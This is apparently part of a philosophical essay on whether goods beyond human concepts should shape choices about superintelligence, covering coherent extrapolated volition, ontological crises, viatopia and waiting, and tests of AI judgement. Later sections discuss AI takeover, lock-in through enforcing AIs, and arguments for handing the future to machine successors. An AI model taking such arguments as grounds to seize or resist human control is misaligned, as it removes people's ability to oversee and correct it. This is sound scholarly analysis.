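Some philosophers think Paul underestimates what people can know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Amy Kind's proposal that someone could imagine an evening's babysitting and scale up gradually to parenthood. The Encyclopedia notes that this kind of reply is weakest for gaining a new sense, which is closer to the present case. Paul's example is a man, deaf from birth, who has built his life within the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. He cannot know what hearing will be like for him, even though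 he can ask people far more like him than a posthuman might be.

Statistics about people who have changed have a related weakness, which is that they may not apply to the person deciding whether to change. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with an argument from Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. A person considering a posthuman life might likewise belong to a group that responds differently, and have no way to find out.

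Instead of asking real people, one could ask what a person would want for herself if she were fully informed, as preference theorists often do. A review by Norlin (1995) describes two objections to this from the philosopher Connie Rosati. One is that the fully informed self may care about different things than the actual person does. For example, a person would need empathy to understand how her tactless remarks hurt her friends. If she actually has none, she may not be moved by what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

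Rosati also doubts that a single mind could appreciate very different lives. A person can taste two flavours of ice cream without changing character, but appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness may require being two different sorts of person. An adviser changeable enough to appreciate both might lack the settled character needed to prefer one to the other.

Norlin thinks this shows the adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. He also suggests an account Rosati might accept, on which full information means only what the actual person is capable of knowing. This would keep the adviser recognisable but exclude any good the person could never conceive. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis from the University of Manitoba, answers Rosati differently, by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so someone who lacks empathy but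 wishes she had it has a reason to listen to her empathetic self. This reply works for an ideal she can describe, but it is less clear that anyone has an ideal specific enough to favour one inconceivable good over another.

These difficulties limit how much Bostrom can draw from Lewis's theory. Solubility depends on what a substance is already like, so clay does not count as soluble just because a chemist could replace it with sugar and add water. Similarly, if we must be given new desires as well as new senses to become acquainted with a good, our approval may reflect those new desires, in which case the good was not a value for us beforehand.

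Bostrom raises a similar doubt about whether a radically different posthuman would still be the same person. He suggests that people survive additions to their abilities more easily than losses, so someone who kept her important memories, activities and feelings could gain a great deal without ceasing to exist. Keeping these things also seems a sensible guide to whose endorsement counts. A woman who gained a new sense, kept her old attachments and loved what she found would be a fairly good judge for her former self, but a mind connected to her only by a causal history would not.

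Paul advises choosing such changes according to whether we want to discover who we will become. Wanting to find out can be a good reason to try something, but it does not show that the result is good, because what we discover may be terrible. *Choosing to be changed* objects that Paul's advice also leaves out a person's present identity and the moral reasons for and against the change.

### A concept that does the work of "good"

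Even an honest and well-informed superintelligence might not mean what we mean by "good". In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) restates a problem from his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. He discusses "ought", but the problem is the same for "good". It involves an imagined community with a concept, good\*, that plays the same role as our concept of good. Its members pursue what is good\* and admire people who bring it about. But good\* applies to different things, perhaps to intricate crystals rather than to happy lives.

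Eklund uses the term "normative role" for whatever is distinctive about the use of concepts like good and ought. The review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives settling deliberation as an example. If another community's concept, good\*, can have the same role as our concept good but pick out a different property, both communities could be right in everything they say. They would know as many truths about what is good\* as we know about what is good. They could say that people ought\* to pursue the good\*, just as we could say that people ought to pursue the good. They could also match any reasons we gave for using our concept with reasons\* for using theirs.

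The superintelligence might therefore correctly report that something is good\* when it is not good. Translators would still render its word for good\* as "good", because the word plays the same role as ours. If Davidson is right about interpretation, nothing would determine whether the machine had a different concept of the good or a different opinion about it.

Some realists can accept all this, because the objective facts they believe in about what is good are compatible with facts about what is good\*. Eklund is challenging the "ardent realist", who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Such a realist has to explain what makes our concept the favoured one. If the explanation is that we ought to use it, the other community can say that they ought\* to use theirs. If the explanation is some descriptive feature, such as simplicity, they can name a different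 feature, which leaves open which feature should guide anyone's choices.

An ardent realist can avoid the problem if a concept's normative role, its role in guiding action, determines what it refers to. Any concept with the same role as "good" would then refer to the same property, so the crystal-makers would be mistaken about the good rather than correct about something else. We might be mistaken about it too. Eklund finds it mysterious how a role in guiding action could determine reference, and thinks a similar problem would remain for communities whose concepts guide action in slightly different ways. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that such a theory of reference would not secure ardent realism anyway, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund's main challenge without it.

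Eklund also considers the possibility that "what to do" expresses a decision rather than a belief. On this view, people who knew every fact about the good and the good\* would still have to decide which to pursue. If that is right, people could find out whether the superintelligence's concept tracks what they call good, but nothing could settle whether it tracks value in some neutral sense.

For human beings choosing a future, that may be the question they wanted answered. A person who asks whether the galaxy is full of something good is asking about good, not good\*, and the existence of another concept does not change the answer. But finding the answer is difficult. People could check that the machine's word agrees with theirs in familiar cases, such as kindness and torture, but two concepts can agree there and diverge elsewhere. The formulas

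x and x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

give the same results when x is 1, 2 or 3. When x is 4, they give 4 and 10. Agreement about everything humans understand is encouraging, but the disputed good lies outside that range.

### Choosing something under a description

Sandberg and Manheim argue that nobody can use a value in a decision without representing it physically. If the person choosing must represent it, and this requires a concept of the good itself, then humans cannot take goods they cannot conceive of into account in their choices. A superintelligence that can represent those goods could take them into account in its own choices. A person deciding whether to hand a choice to a superintelligence may also be able to consider them, because she can refer to them indirectly, for instance as "whatever wiser judges would favour".

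People often act on such descriptions. Nolan gives the example of a soldier who wants to follow orders, whatever they are. When the captain orders him to climb a hill and plant a flag, he does so, although he never cared about flags on hills. His desire to obey represented the task before he knew what it was. Blackford notes that someone training for a role can want to have the values appropriate to it, "whatever they might turn out to be".

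A person can even put a number on a good that she knows only by description, much as a bidder can value a sealed box. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance that what wiser judges favour is worth 100 common-sense utopias, and a 90 per cent chance that it is worth one. Its expected value is then

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 common-sense utopias.

This is enough to let an inconceivable good affect a decision, so the premise about representation does not exclude such goods from human choices, as long as describing a good counts as representing it.

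But the description is much less useful than a concept of the good itself would be. The soldier cannot start climbing until he knows which hill. If someone were offered two inconceivable goods, each favoured by some wise judge, they would have no basis for ranking them. Her figure of 10.9 utopias also rests on guesses that she can't test, because she has no acquaintance with the good.

The description may also fail to pick anything out, because wise judges might disagree and "wiser" is itself an evaluative word. The crystal-makers would nominate judges who were wiser\*, and those judges would favour crystals. A person has to use standards she already has to specify whose wisdom she means. That is easier for someone who wants to become a doctor, since she has met doctors, but Blackford observes that radical enhancement offers no such role models.

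### Whether unknown goods and unknown bads cancel

If there are goods beyond human concepts, there are probably also bads beyond them. A natural reply is that the two cancel out, because people have no more reason to expect inconceivable joys than inconceivable miseries. They could then ignore both and choose based on what they understand.

That is reasonable for most everyday decisions, where nobody has reason to think that either option makes an unknown good more likely than an unknown bad of the same size. But exact cancelling requires equal probabilities as well as equal sizes. Let N be the size of the unknown good and of the unknown bad, and p and q their probabilities if someone takes a certain option. Together they contribute

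pN − qN = (p − q)N

to its expected value. Suppose N is a billion common-sense utopias and p exceeds q by only one in a million. The difference is then worth 1,000 utopias, more than anything familiar at stake. If a ceiling on value and an equal limit on badness kept N to ten utopias, the same difference would be worth a hundred-thousandth of one. The cancelling reply is therefore much safer for people who think value has a low ceiling. Anyone who rejects fanaticism may also refuse to let such a small difference in probability decide the matter.

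Not knowing which of two outcomes is likelier is also different from having evidence that they are equally likely. A person might put the chance of heads at one half for a coin she has never seen tossed, and also for a coin that has landed heads on 5,000 of 10,000 tosses. Ten heads in a row should change her estimate a lot for the first coin and hardly at all for the second. Unknown goods and bads are like the first coin, so a little evidence could make one seem likelier than the other.

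We have some evidence of this kind when the choice is about who will control the future. Minds that look for what is good by human standards, and can recognise it when they find it, will tend to create more of the unknown goods and avoid the unknown bads. A mind with unrelated goals has no reason to do either, and might create inconceivable suffering as a side effect. The unknowns therefore count in favour of a future controlled by the first kind of mind, rather than cancelling out.

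## Aiming at value that cannot yet be described

A mind that looked for what is good by human standards might find goods no human can conceive of. But someone would first have to tell it what to look for, and they could not list the goods they cannot conceive of.

### Instructions from ants

A superintelligence would have options that humans could never have thought of, so no human can give an example of one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer uses an analogy instead. He supposes that ants somehow had a technically successful way to make humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and writes seven short memoirs by humans aligned in different ways.

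| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, without studying anything | A disease destroys colonies and nobody knows why |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Study disease, but help only with the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
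| Tell the ants what they learn, but never intervene | Nobody can explain infection to an ant |
| Use their knowledge, but only in ways an ant would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants and their hills unchanged | They settle other planets to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
| Whatever they think ants would want if ants understood it | A divided council decides that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

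Tight restrictions rule out the antifungal, which would have helped the ants most, while looser ones permit the anteater farms, which the ants could neither foresee nor understand afterwards. The council tries to avoid both problems, but Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

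Like the comparison with chimpanzees, this analogy is weakest on language, which ants lack. A patient who has never heard of antifungals can still ask a doctor for whatever will cure her, but an ant cannot make that kind of request for its colony. Conitzer considers whether humans, with enough help, could understand everything important that a superintelligence does. He sees no reason to be confident that they could, and notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. They do use it successfully, though. The memoirs make a good case against limiting a superintelligence to familiar tasks and actions, but a less convincing one against more general instructions, which people, unlike ants, can give.

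### Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

Even a clear instruction can stop making sense when a machine learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that does not include atoms, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists.

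In a smaller example, a robot believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's solution is to match each new cell to the old cells it most resembles. A program searches for the matching that lets each model best predict the movements and observations of the other. The value of a new cell s is then an average of the old values, weighted by how well each old cell i matches it:

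v<sub>new</sub>(s) = Σ P(i | s) · v<sub>old</sub>(i).

The table gives the best matching from ten runs. The last column is an added example in which the robot's goal was the cell just before the right-hand end.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the cell before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
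| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is unchanged because the robot can detect when it is at an end. The other goal becomes slightly less precise, and the robot now also gives some value to the middle cell.

Under this method, nothing in the new model can be worth more than the best thing in the old one, because an average can never be higher than the highest number in it. If the extra cell contained something better than anything in the old model, the robot would undervalue it. A machine that translated human values this way could preserve familiar goods through a revolution in physics, but it could never conclude that it had found something better than the best of them.

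De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. For example, people who care about ghosts and then learn that there are none have to decide what to do with that concern.

### Asking what people would want

People could tell a machine to work out what they would want if they understood more, instead of giving it a list of good things. Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity.

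In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue for a similar approach by imagining an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and permanently and literally enforce any moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one experience. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. A committed hedonist might accept the first result, but most people would reject all three. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend looking instead at theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

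*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains the best-known proposal of this kind. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should treat humanity the same way, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

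The proposal resembles Lewis's theory that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, but it is an instruction for a machine, not an account of what value is. Yudkowsky also meant it only as a starting point. The AI would replace itself with some other arrangement if people's extrapolated wishes favoured one.

Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of an extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person now. Fred would agree about the box as soon as he heard where the diamond was. Other wishes would take years of education to explain, and some would be incomprehensible to him. A wish for a good beyond human concepts is at the far end of this scale.

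Yudkowsky suggests that such distant wishes should carry more weight as reasons to forbid things than as reasons to require them. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand, that might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. A later passage in the same essay treats this as a rule that humanity might adopt, not as part of the AI's initial design. The rule protects people from a faulty extrapolation. But if most possible value lies in goods nobody can comprehend, a machine that followed the rule strictly would preserve the chance of creating them but never do so.

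### When idealised selves disagree

Extrapolation requires a process of reflection, and the result may depend on which process people choose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work on idealised selves Forethought cites, argues that there may be no privileged process.

Human values are a mix of feelings, habits and principles that often conflict, and a person who reflects on them has to decide which to keep. This makes it hard to say whether reflection has revealed her values or replaced them. The problem would not arise if her goals were stored in one part of her brain, because a machine could leave that part alone and add knowledge everywhere else. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns almost everyone who reads it into an egoist. An altruist who knows it would convert her too regards reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would regard it as an insight.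 It is unclear whether a fully informed version of her should have read it.

She could choose the process herself, but she may be torn about how to reflect, or choose badly. Leaving the choice to her idealised self would be circular, because she needs a process to define that self. Her approval of the process afterwards would not be enough either, since brainwashing can also produce approval. There is also no obvious point at which she has reflected enough, since a hundred copies of her thinking for a million years would presumably be better than ten copies thinking for a thousand.

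Defenders of extrapolation can hope that most reasonable processes lead to similar conclusions, but Forethought doubts this. It compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in straight lines can end up at most 20 metres apart, but if they walk 100 miles, they can end up 200 miles apart. Similarly, people today may agree as much as they do partly because they have not reflected for long. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which physical structures produce well-being most efficiently and which experiences are best. Forethought sees little reason for them to choose the same ones from a vast range if there are no objective moral facts.

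Objective moral facts would make agreement more likely, but people might not act on it. Forethought expects that the correct moral view would seem weird or even alien to most people, and they might prefer not to learn it.

Partial agreement among a person's possible idealised selves could still be useful. Hardly any of them would want to fill the galaxies with bricks or torture, even if they disagreed completely about what to create instead. That supports letting extrapolated wishes rule out outcomes more readily than require them.

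Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her possible selves as advisers and take responsibility for choosing among them. This is sensible advice for a person, who can keep choosing throughout her life. But a machine asked to extrapolate everyone's values needs a process before it can start, and whoever chooses that process may largely determine the result.

### Keeping the choice open

People could instead postpone the decision. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost hikers can head for higher ground to get a better view before choosing a route. Similarly, MacAskill suggests that a society could seek wealth, knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe without agreeing on what it will use them for. It would also keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so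 that better arguments tend to win. One version is the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Ord have promoted, a safe and stable period in which people work out what the best society would be.

Conitzer gives another reason for delay. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning it would require solving every problem in philosophy. Computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they have little hope of solving efficiently in every case. He thinks a long period of reflection might lead to good enough solutions here too, if people can avoid a race to build superintelligence first.

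Delay would achieve little if someone fixed the future in the meantime. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how advanced AI could make such lock-in easier. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. It could regularly reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. Digital rulers could live indefinitely, whereas past rulers eventually died. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for instance, could make himself permanently certain that his faith was true.

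Preventing lock-in may itself require something very hard to overturn. MacAskill lists enough stability to protect its institutions as a possible feature of a viatopia. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objects that this kind of plan needs a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. The objection is serious, because a body that can stop everyone else from locking in the future is well placed to do so itself. The post adds that no power on Earth could rule for ever, because it would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, but that would not help people who live before then.

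Waiting would be more useful if people's minds improved in the meantime. Conitzer deliberately leaves this out by assuming that human brains remain roughly as they are. If people enhanced themselves gradually, each generation could judge the next before going further, and nobody would have to trust a completely alien mind. But many small changes can add up to a very large one, and each generation might approve of a step that the first would have hated. Some people could remain unenhanced and keep the right to stop the process, but they would understand it less and less.

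### A small calculation

A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that using all reachable resources now for the best known goods is worth 1. If people wait, there is a 10 per cent chance that they find a use ten times as good. Waiting puts 0.2 per cent of the resources out of reach, which is about what ten million years would cost on Ord's figures. There is also a 30 per cent risk that values drift so far that the result is worthless by the standards of those who decided to wait. The expected value of waiting is

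(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) × 0.998 × 0.7 ≈ 1.33.

Waiting is therefore better than acting now, and it remains better until the risk of drift reaches about 47 per cent.

A civilisation could also use half of its resources now and save the rest. That has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.66 = 1.16, which is less than saving everything, but it secures a value of 0.5 even if the later decisions go badly.

A low ceiling on value would weaken the case for waiting. If the best possible discovery were only 1.25 times as good as what people already know, a risk of drift above about 2 per cent would make waiting worse than acting now.

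Drift in values would be a much bigger problem than lost galaxies. If the chance of a ruinous change in values were one in 10,000 each year, the total risk would reach 47 per cent after about 6,400 years. Over the same period, only about one in a million reachable galaxies would have moved out of reach. The model leaves out other harms of delay, such as extinction during the wait or people dying before they could benefit.

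It also treats discovering a better good and drifting towards worse values as separate events, but the people who decided to wait might not be able to tell them apart. In both cases, the civilisation would want things its founders did not.

### Checking a claim about value

Mathematicians can check results that they did not produce and may not understand. If a machine writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check does not require understanding the theorem, knowing why it matters, or trusting the machine that wrote the proof.

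Some AI research uses a rougher version of this. The AI company Anthropic describes automated researchers that try to fix one fault at a time in another AI model. Each one proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and measures the result on safety benchmarks. Each fix is judged by an objective score, so a persuasive but useless proposal fails. Anthropic contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people could misjudge the work and let an automated researcher's errors through.

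A program could not verify a claim to have found a new good. It could check that an argument for the claim was valid, but not that the argument's moral premises were true. It also could not score the new good by testing it, because someone would first have to decide what the score should measure.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some evidence about how well current AI systems judge matters that no program can check. It gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test used only judgements they held with strong confidence. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about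 4 per cent of the time.

The result is a reason not to assume that good judgement comes automatically with a model's other abilities. But 92 pairs is a small sample, and a commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More importantly, the test scores models on their agreement with human researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Baig and colleagues' test can therefore show whether a model shares human judgement, but not whether it has surpassed it.

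*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness in how AI systems generate ideas. The researchers gave AI agents a research area's literature through 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in the same area in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the human work. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The researchers take this to mean that those ideas were weak, not that people had overlooked good ones. That is probably right for today's systems, but an expert might also give a low rating to an excellent idea she could not appreciate.

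Without a proof checker for value, people could still test those who judge it. Before trusting volunteers who praise a new experience, they could ask a separate machine to design a worthless experience and see whether volunteers praised it just as warmly. They could also begin with small, reversible trials and ask AI systems with different designs and training whether they agreed. These checks would not prove that the new experience was valuable, but they could expose some false claims before anyone committed a galaxy's resources to them.

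### Handing the future to successors

If machines may come to know more about value than people can, perhaps people should let them take over. Some would welcome this. On the total view, minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources could create a much better future than humans could. Ted Chu calls for humanity to create "cosmic beings" in a similar spirit. Hanson complains that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

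Conitzer's memoir about the unchanging anthill illustrates that discomfort. In it, countless humans across many planets devote themselves to protecting one species that does not know what a planet is. Similarly, if machines had lives that mattered, keeping them permanently in service to humanity could be a terrible waste as well as a wrong to them.

Forethought points out that after an AI takeover, the machines would probably build a civilisation of their own rather than leave the universe empty. Anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long term must therefore judge that this civilisation would be worse than one under human control. MacAskill suspects that most readers do think so. Their reason is presumably that human control makes it more likely that someone will look for what is good by human standards. That reason applies less to successors that people have deliberately designed to continue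 the search.

Others fear that humans would count for very little, even with well-meaning successors. People building a road seldom change its route to spare beetles, even though they do not hate them. A superintelligence that cared about every mind in proportion to its capacity for well-being might treat people similarly, and regard the resources that keep them alive as wasted. Counting all minds above some threshold equally would not help much either. The superintelligence might then fill the universe with whichever qualifying minds needed the fewest resources, and humans would need more.

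A specific commitment to humanity would protect people more directly, and it need not take many resources. Leaving the Sun and its planets to humans would use one of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach. But a machine that only maximised total value would not leave them even that one star, so people would have to secure the commitment before giving up control.

Moral realism does not settle the dispute. A realist may feel safer with a superintelligence in control, because it is more likely than people to discover what is right. Conitzer asks what would happen if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone might believe a superintelligence that reached this conclusion and still refuse out of loyalty to other people, while someone else might think that refusing would be selfish on a cosmic scale.

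In practice people would also have to decide whether to believe the promises made about the successors. They could hand over control later if these proved true, but they might never get it back if they handed it over too early. On the model of waiting, that risk favours delay as long as values are unlikely to drift. The case for delay is weaker if the machines are already conscious and unhappy in their service, because much of the harm from waiting would then fall on them.
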